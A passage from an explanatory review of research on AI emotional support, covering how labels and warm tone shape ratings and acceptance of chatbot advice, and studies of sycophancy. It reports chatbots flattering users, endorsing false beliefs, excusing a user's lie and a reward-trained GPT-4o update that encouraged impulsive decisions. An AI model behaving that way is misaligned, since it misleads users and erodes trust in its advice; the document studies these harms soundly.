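| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher in both columns, but the scores depended more on the supposed author than on the real one. Likewise, the Swedish clinicians preferred the answer they attributed to an expert 94% of the time, regardless of who had written it.

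The panel rated each reply before guessing who wrote it, so people who found a reply caring may have concluded that a human wrote it. These figures therefore don't prove that beliefs about the author changed the ratings.

Experiments that randomly label replies as human or AI can show whether believing a human wrote a reply makes people rate it more highly. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such experiments with 6,282 people, who described their own emotional situations and received replies. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had. In one experiment, participants waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI was supposedly writing. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had written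 them.

The effect in that experiment was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a different model and found a somewhat larger effect (*d* = 0.47). Unlike the panels in most of the other studies, these participants judged replies to their own experiences. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, Rubin and colleagues also found that some people would wait days for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

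In Brandtzaeg and Skjuve's study, knowing who wrote each answer shifted preferences towards health professionals. The study showed 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 questions that young people had sent to a public help service, each with one answer from a health professional and one from ChatGPT. Among participants who did not know who wrote the answers, 39% recommended only ChatGPT's, 27% recommended only the professionals', and the rest recommended both or some of each. ChatGPT's lead could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Among participants who did know, 24% favoured ChatGPT and 46% favoured the professionals, a clear difference.

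When people knew the author, complaints that ChatGPT's answers were too general also rose from 7% to 19%, and complaints that they were cold or too factual rose from 8% to 16%. The label may have prompted people to look for faults that were there, or led them to see faults that weren't. No experts assessed the answers in the study, so we can't tell which happened.

Telling people which replies came from an AI doesn't always reverse their preference for those replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that 556 people preferred AI replies to human ones, even when they knew the source. In one of the four experiments, trained crisis responders wrote the human replies. But the raters were bystanders, who may care less than the person in distress about whether a human is replying.

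People may reasonably rate the same words lower when they come from an AI, because they value the time another person spent on a message. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised care and shared feeling. In the Norwegian study, knowing who wrote the reply significantly lowered ChatGPT's rating only for making the person feel "seen and heard", not for relevance, clarity or usefulness. The label seems to affect how much people feel cared for more than what they think of the advice.

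### Skill or style

Several findings suggest that AI is skilled at supportive writing. Trained clinicians rated AI answers at least as highly as experts' answers when they didn't know which were which, so the high ratings don't come only from readers who lack the knowledge to judge. The ratings also don't depend on mistaking the AI for a human. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, recognised AI advice about self-discipline more readily than human advice. They still ranked it above the most popular Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

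Jha and colleagues relied less on general impressions. They tested AI on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, and coders scored the replies against a standard manual. One measure was the share of "complex" reflections, which add meaning to what the patient said instead of just repeating it. In transcripts of real sessions, this share was 96% for the AI and 39% for the psychiatrist. But the AI's replies were also much longer, with medians of 27 to 46 words against the psychiatrist's 7. The models were also replying to past conversations, so no patient responded to what they wrote.

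Other findings suggest that style explains part of the ratings. Kumar and colleagues' raters preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a generally more capable model did not receive higher ratings. In Hatch and colleagues' study, a language-analysis program also scored ChatGPT's replies as more empathic than the experts'. When the researchers adjusted for length and the kinds of words used, the gap fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations and was no longer reliable. That estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 36 replies, and the researchers did not make the same adjustment to the panel's ratings.

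Some of AI's advantage may come from what the humans were asked or allowed to write. The professionals at the Norwegian service are not allowed to give individual healthcare recommendations, but ChatGPT had no such rule. This could be why, among young people who did not know who had written the answers, 34% praised ChatGPT's for concrete advice and only 5% praised the professionals' for the same reason. These readers mentioned a compassionate tone more often for the professionals (30%, against 12% for ChatGPT). In that study, AI's appeal had more to do with practical advice and clear structure than with warmth.

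Style and skill also overlap, since writing clearly and recognising what the person feels are part of good support. But these ratings are weak evidence about the other parts of good support. Wang and colleagues checked that none of their answers contained harmful content, and Hatch and colleagues entered only ChatGPT's best attempts. Raters therefore mostly saw AI writing at its best, and could have been right to rate it highly even if they couldn't recognise a bad reply in the same style.

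## Whether a warm tone makes people accept wrong advice

People may like a warm reply without being more likely to believe it. Researchers test whether warmth affects what people accept (its utilisation, in the lens model) by showing them the same answers in a warm or a neutral style. They test whether warmth indicates accuracy (its validity) by making chatbots warmer and counting their errors. If warm replies were usually more accurate, trusting them more would make sense.

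### A cheerful chatbot and six hard questions

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers. Others saw the same content with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and a friendly offer of more help at the end. Everyone could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

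The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.030), and had almost the same effect when the answer was right (p = 0.057). The two effects are so similar in size that there is no reason to think warmth works mainly on wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because only that one was statistically significant.

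The table shows agreement rates, calculated from the published estimates, for a participant who was average on every other measure and got a wrong first answer from the chatbot. Accepting a right answer is a hit, and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm.

| Chatbot | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 35% | 1.05 | −0.15 |
| Warm | 85% | 53% | 0.98 | −0.57 |

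These figures are rough recalculations, not results from the paper. If people accepted 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers, they could plausibly have accepted anywhere from 37% to 68% of the warm chatbot's. On these estimates, warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, but hardly changed how well they could tell the two apart. This fits the finding that warmth had no significant effect on their overall accuracy.

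The analysis adjusts for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported all three after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its tone could have affected these ratings. Adjusting for them can distort the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, and the true effect of warmth could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

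When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven participants mentioned its warmth. Four of them held it against the chatbot, including one who found it "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth works subconsciously. But the other participants may have noticed the tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

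### Who checked, and whether it helped

Trust in chatbots mattered about as much as warmth. An increase of one standard deviation in trust doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer. It also made people more likely to accept a right one, so trusting participants were no more or less accurate overall. The paper calls this prior trust, but participants reported it after the six questions. Some may have trusted the chatbot less because they had just noticed its mistakes.

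Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. Checking was largely habitual. For every question, 82 people opened at least one page without AI content, while 63 people never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and its tone had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

People who consulted other AI tools more often, including AI summaries in search results, gave more correct answers. Visiting ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with another AI as a possible strategy, but they also found that individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of quiz.

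The experiment may also understate how useful web search is elsewhere. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who searched could easily find a page that supported the mistake.

### A warm assistant that argued with experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), by the same researchers, found a different result when the chatbot had to change people's minds. In the study, 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the risk estimates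 were too high without openly disagreeing with the experts, and then repeated both steps.

The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis in the warm version. It also varied in whether it explained its points in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant's style | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Rejected the budget after first approving it |
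|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 | 58% |
| Neutral and personalised | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm and personalised | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for differences between participants, warmth alone reduced the assistant's effect on confidence by 7.7 points (p = 0.022). Warmth did not reduce the effect when the assistant also personalised its explanations, and it made no significant difference when averaged over both kinds of explanation.

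Warmth also did not detectably change people's decisions. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57.1% of those with a neutral assistant and 57.0% of those with a warm one later rejected it. With groups of this size, the true difference could be up to about 11 percentage points in either direction.

The budget question had no right answer, so switching to the assistant's side was not necessarily a mistake. This also makes the result for AI literacy hard to interpret. Participants who said they were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, although they thought the assistant was less honest and more biased. In the quiz, people who scored higher on a nearly identical scale were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing these terms may help people check a fact without making them more resistant to an argument.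 Yazan and colleagues also suggest that the scale may partly measure confidence.

### How both results could be right

In the quiz, participants wanted a fact and often found conflicting sources. A friendly tone may have made them more likely to side with the chatbot when they were unsure. In the budget task, the assistant was trying to change participants' minds, so its praise may have looked like a sales technique. Emojis may also have made it seem less competent on a serious public question. Yazan and colleagues offer similar explanations but did not test them.

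The loss of persuasiveness was also a change in confidence, whereas the quiz result concerned choices. Even so, the results for decisions are hard to reconcile unless the effect of warmth depends on the setting. The recalculated quiz figures suggest that warmth made people 18 points more likely to accept a wrong answer, which is a larger effect than the budget results easily allow. One of the findings may also be due to chance, since the p-values for the increase in agreement and the loss of persuasiveness were not far below the usual 0.05 threshold.

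Neither task resembles emotional advice. The quiz was factual, the budget was a civic decision, and the warmth in both was mostly cheerfulness and praise. That tone would be out of place in a reply to a bereaved woman, and sympathy might affect her differently. She might reject good advice from a chatbot that ignored her loss, whereas a curt chatbot does a quiz participant no harm.

No published experiment appears to have varied the warmth of emotional advice independently of its quality. In the closest experiments, Chi and colleagues' friend and therapist roles changed the advice as well as the tone, and Denecke and Gabarron varied the confidence of wrong medical advice rather than its warmth. A direct test could use four replies to the woman whose sister isn't answering. Two would call the sister cruel and two would ask what she had said, with one of each pair written sympathetically and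 the other plainly. If sympathy made readers more willing to accept both kinds of advice, it would be lowering their threshold for accepting advice in general. If it made them more willing to accept only the reply that calls the sister cruel, it would be making them worse at telling the two kinds apart.

### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that warmth came with lower accuracy, which makes it a poor cue for users. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations with real users and asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 responses in them warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the new versions (that is, continued the models' training on this smaller set of examples). The models ranged from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, and newer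 models have since overtaken all of them.

The researchers tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The average increase for ordinary questions was below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

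Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Warm models also agreed more often with users who stated a false belief, raising errors by 11 points compared with the original models. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm model expresses sympathy and says the user is right. This sycophancy matters most when the false belief concerns the user's own life. However, the main tests used factual questions with a sad sentence attached, not requests for emotional support. The paper has only early evidence that warm models also agree too readily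 when people ask for personal advice.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors in the warm models.

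### The case against blaming warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the extra training may have caused much of the damage after all, because training a model on casual, multi-turn conversations can make it worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone. To test this, they collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original responses and one on warm rewrites.

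The table shows the average change in accuracy, calculated from the published scores, on the three tests most comparable with the earlier study. They cover misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

| Model | Trained on original responses | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

The models became less accurate even when nobody had made the responses warmer. Accuracy fell slightly more with warm rewrites than without them in two models, and clearly less in the third. Averaged over all three, it fell by about 6 points with or without warm rewrites, which is close to the increase in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

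Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. With these, warm training barely changed the scores on the same three tests. But it still lowered honesty scores on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. For all three models, versions that learned to use warmth only for emotional topics scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones. There was no version with an unchanged tone for comparison, so the lower scores may not be entirely due to warmth.

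The reply does not explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate. If training on the conversations themselves reduced accuracy, training on cold rewrites of them should have reduced it somewhat too. Cold rewriting may have offset this harm because short, direct answers suit factual tests. The warm rewrites in the later study may also have been clearer or more accurate than the older responses they replaced, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The studies also used different models and amounts of data. A better control would have the same AI rewrite every response in a neutral style, so that the versions differed only in tone.

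Instructing a model to be warm can change its accuracy without any extra training. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the earlier study's warmth instructions, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, though part of that drop may come from the scoring, which could mark down a correct answer for its wording. The same instructions raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructions to be warm could increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

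### Sadness and false beliefs in the two studies

The reply also casts some doubt on whether emotional messages make warm models lose more accuracy than others. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions and tested two of their models. On four tests of factual and medical accuracy, the original models lost about 3 points on average and the warm versions about 2.5. But these were the warm models trained on test-like examples, and the averages combine all four emotions. So the result doesn't rule out that sadness is a particular problem for warm models trained on ordinary conversations.

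The reply also doesn't settle whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. In its sycophancy test, models gave opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research after being told what the user thought. The original models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could not have raised that rate much. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with correct answers, on which the original models had more room to get worse.

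### What a warm tone tells the user

The two groups disagree about whether warmth causes errors, but neither found that making a model warmer reliably makes it more accurate. A developer can add warmth with a single instruction, and the effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. Users therefore have no good reason to expect better advice from the warmer of two chatbots.

Most users, however, read one reply from one chatbot. To judge that reply by its warmth, they would need to know whether the chatbot's warmer replies are right more or less often than its cooler ones, and neither study measured this. The closest evidence is the near-zero correlation that Chi and colleagues found between soothing and endorsement. If the same is true of other flaws, users can't tell from a reply's warmth whether it is right or wrong.

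If a warm tone also makes a chatbot wrong more often, the extra errors would compound its effect on what people accept. Suppose a neutral chatbot gives wrong answers to 20% of questions and its users accept 35% of those, as the recalculated quiz figures suggest. They would accept a wrong answer to about 7% of their questions. If a warm version was wrong 27% of the time and users accepted 53% of its errors, the figure would double to about 14%. If developers could make the chatbot warmer without adding errors, the figure would still rise to about 11%, because users would accept more of the existing errors.

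## When agreement is mistaken for good advice

A chatbot can tell people what they want to hear without sounding warm. If the bereaved woman asks whether her sister is punishing her, it might calmly answer that three unanswered messages do suggest a deliberate choice. This presents her guess as a finding. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery that goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests justify.

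A sycophantic reply can contradict what a user says while still approving of the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In their example, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you".

### Why agreement rarely looks like a mistake

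A reply that repeats the reader's own conclusion gives her little reason to check it, unlike a false statement about heartburn, which may clash with something she already knows.

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by picking true statements that fit their idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) contrasts this with hallucination, in which a model invents facts. In the paper's notation, the sycophantic chatbot draws examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the evidence one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of from the evidence the world produces. A user who takes these examples for a fair sample becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth.

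Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60% chance that her sister is punishing her. The chatbot points out three things from her own account that fit this idea, each twice as likely if her sister is punishing her as if she isn't. If the woman treats them as a fair sample, her odds rise from 1.5 to 12, and she should be 92% sure. But if the chatbot would have found three such points whatever the truth was, they are not evidence either way, and she should still be at 60%. She would need to know how the chatbot chose its points to know which calculation applies.

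The paper tested the idea by having people guess the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it. That was nearly five times the share among people who worked with an ordinary GPT chatbot, which behaved no differently from one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Guessing a number rule is very different from talking about grief, but it has a right answer to measure against.

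When a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel, it starts with only her side. A careful friend might make up for this by asking how the other person sees things. The sycophantic chatbot in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, and a user absorbed in her own side is unlikely to notice the omission.

The wording of a response can also hide its agreement with the user. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the models Cheng and colleagues tested rarely said outright that the user was right. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model excused the lie in language that reads like analysis, replying that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

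### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and people responded to requests for personal advice. Their main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though the 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over two sets of questions.

One set had 3,027 general requests for advice. People, mostly popular commenters on Reddit, affirmed the user's action in 39% of the cases that counted. The models averaged about 87%, which was 48 points higher. The other set had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had found the poster in the wrong, so the human rate was zero by design. The models judged the poster not to be in the wrong in 51% of them. A third set, which had no human comparison,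 contained statements describing potentially harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models affirmed 47% of these.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly did not affirm what the user had done. For a typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also gives results that count every reply. In those results, nearly all the models still affirmed users more than people did, but two small models gave explicit approval less often than people.

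The 51% is also ambiguous, because a model that decided by coin toss would clear about half of the people who were in the wrong. Without the models' verdicts on people who were in the right, we can't tell whether the models are lenient or just bad at judging who is in the wrong. The general advice questions make leniency the more likely explanation.

The team tested these models between March and August 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but it persists elsewhere. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of opinion questions. On a test of common misconceptions, in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model's accuracy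 was 59.6% without special instructions and 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first.

### What agreement did to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong.

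The third experiment is closer to real use. Each of its 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers chose fairly minor, ambiguous kinds of conflict to avoid distressing anyone. They had modified the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

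The table shows how far the sycophantic version moved people's answers compared with the other version, in points on scales with a maximum of 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
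| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. In their own conflicts, participants who received sycophantic replies felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change than the others. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

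Agreement affected people least when the conflict was their own. They knew what had happened and had probably made up their minds long before, which may have made them harder to sway. But the live conversations differed from the single replies in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that having a real stake protects people.

The experiment that varied tone is the closest so far to the four-reply test of sympathy. Some participants read a verdict in the casual, intimate style of a close friend, while others read the same verdict in a neutral, machine-like style. The verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but the style made no significant difference to either. However, a friend's casual style is not quite the same as sympathy, and the participants were only imagining the conflict.

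In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply more and rated it higher when they were told a person had written it than when they believed it came from an AI. But the reply swayed them about as much in both cases, so being wary of AI did not protect them from the influence of its agreement.

### A flatterer compared with a critic

According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, not with a good adviser. It can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more confident and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves.

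This also changes what the quality ratings mean. People who rated the critic lower may have been right to, since it would have condemned them whatever they had done. Nobody had judged who was to blame in the real conflicts, so some of the participants who came away more convinced that they were right may well have been right.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. This suggests that people readily read agreement into a reply.

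*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the *Science* study, did include a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives and neither agreed nor disagreed. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the effect in *Science* may therefore have come from the critical chatbot used for comparison. Or people may have felt that the neutral chatbot agreed with them too, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of agreement.

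### Whether people noticed

Stanford's article about the study says that participants judged the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI to be objective "at the same rate", which suggests they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. This has become one of the best-known claims about the study, but the evidence for it is weak.

In the preprint, the evidence on perceived objectivity comes from comments participants wrote about the AI. A language model counted how many comments described it as objective, fair or unbiased. For the sycophantic version 7% did, and for the other version 8% did, a difference that was not significant. Nobody had asked these participants to rate objectivity, and more than nine in ten didn't mention it. The preprint calls the analysis limited and exploratory.

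Even a proper rating would be hard to interpret, because one chatbot consistently sided with the user and the other against them. A reader who could spot bias perfectly would have called both equally biased, so the two rates would still have matched.

The comments show that some people will call a chatbot unbiased when all it has done is agree with them. One participant praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". This may matter because, in the experiment that varied the stated author, agreement most swayed the people who saw the adviser as more objective. It is unclear which caused which, though, since people have good reason to call a reply objective when it has just said they were right.

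People can recognise sycophancy well when researchers ask them about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than those at the opposite extreme, by 2.32 standard deviations. With such different chatbots to compare, and knowing from the questions what to look for, they had a much easier task than readers in Chi and colleagues' study, who often missed that a kind reply endorsed the writer's account.

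Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* study, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that this is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His account fits the evidence better than the claim that users can't detect flattery. A person may notice that a chatbot agrees with her, take this as a sign that she is right, and never consider that it would also have agreed with the opposite story.

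### Which people to compare a chatbot with

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect, and calls sycophancy a predictable result of training models on users' preferences, but objects to the human comparison. In passages quoted by Simanaitis in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter one another too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use.

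In a reply published under the same title, Cheng and colleagues say that the right comparison depends on what people take the AI to be. Users may treat the same chatbot as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and these roles call for different amounts of agreement. The study used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as external and neutral. Paid online raters gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues say it is an open question whether close friends would side with the user as often as the models did.

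Meng's point about the 49% is fair. If the woman rang her best friend, the friend might well call the sister cruel, and a study that compared chatbots with best friends might find a much smaller gap. But the woman knows her friend is loyal and can discount her friend's opinion. If she believes the chatbot is neutral, she will give the same words more weight. A chatbot could therefore mislead her more than a friend would, even if it agreed with her no more often.

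The letter doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other and didn't need a human standard.

### Choosing the chatbot that agrees

Some people may prefer agreement without mistaking it for good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

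In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (0.73), but no higher for information and practical advice (0.07). These users seem to have distinguished comfort from advice better than the ratings in *Science* suggest.

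People who choose a chatbot for its company may also act on its advice. In a study of 1,364 people over three weeks of regular conversations, users of a sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than users of a neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they enjoy extra praise. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, though it was instructed to stay respectful. The two versions instructed to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version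 in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference. The ordinary model also agreed with users most of the time already, so further agreement may have had little room to raise its ratings.

The accurate version got lower ratings even though the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. Neither task was emotional, and someone in distress might be more bothered by a challenge, or might need one more.

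### How approval gets into a model

These preferences matter beyond the single conversation because developers train models on them. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, which gives any reply a score, $r$. The standard formula links the scores to the choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

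The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the odds that the adjusted chatbot gives reply A instead of reply B are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that people choose the reply that calls the sister cruel 55% of the time and the reply that asks what she said 45% of the time. The difference in score is then 0.20. If the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, it will now call the sister cruel 88% of the time. Training doesn't just copy people's slight preference for agreement but can turn it into a strong habit.

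The example assumes that nothing else counteracts the preference, which is rarely true. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also train models on material derived from written principles, though human feedback is still central. They also point out that most of this feedback records what people like at the time, which may not serve them in the long run.

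Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are another kind of feedback. Unlike the choices of paid raters, they come from users with real problems. But only some users click, and they usually do so within moments of the reply.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a post the week after the release, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

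Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's usual tests showed nothing wrong, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The public noticed the problem within days. People could compare the update with the version they had used the week before, and they shared the most absurd examples online. A user judging a single, subtler reply alone has no earlier version to compare it with and no shared examples to help them.

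Withdrawing the failed update removed an extreme case of sycophancy, but the ordinary tendency remained. Cheng and colleagues took the sycophantic replies for their imagined conflicts from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released months before that update.

### What users approved of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to analyse the conversations, without any researcher reading users' private messages. The models checked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

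Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But a moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk of false beliefs usually came from sycophantic validation, and the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. The reply about the cruel sister closely fits this description.

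Users were seldom passive. They asked "am I wrong?" or "does he love me?", and usually accepted the answer without argument.

To see how users felt about such exchanges, the team ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. If users had noticed these features and disliked them, one would expect a smaller share.

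Approval was well below average for conversations with signs that users had acted. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then told it things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". This finding is partly circular, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one of those signs. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings, presumably because the users didn't know it was false.

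These results have a selection problem because, as Anthropic notes, people who leave ratings may not be typical users and tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so the user may have approved of something other than the doubtful part. The researchers could not know how the same user would have rated a more balanced reply.

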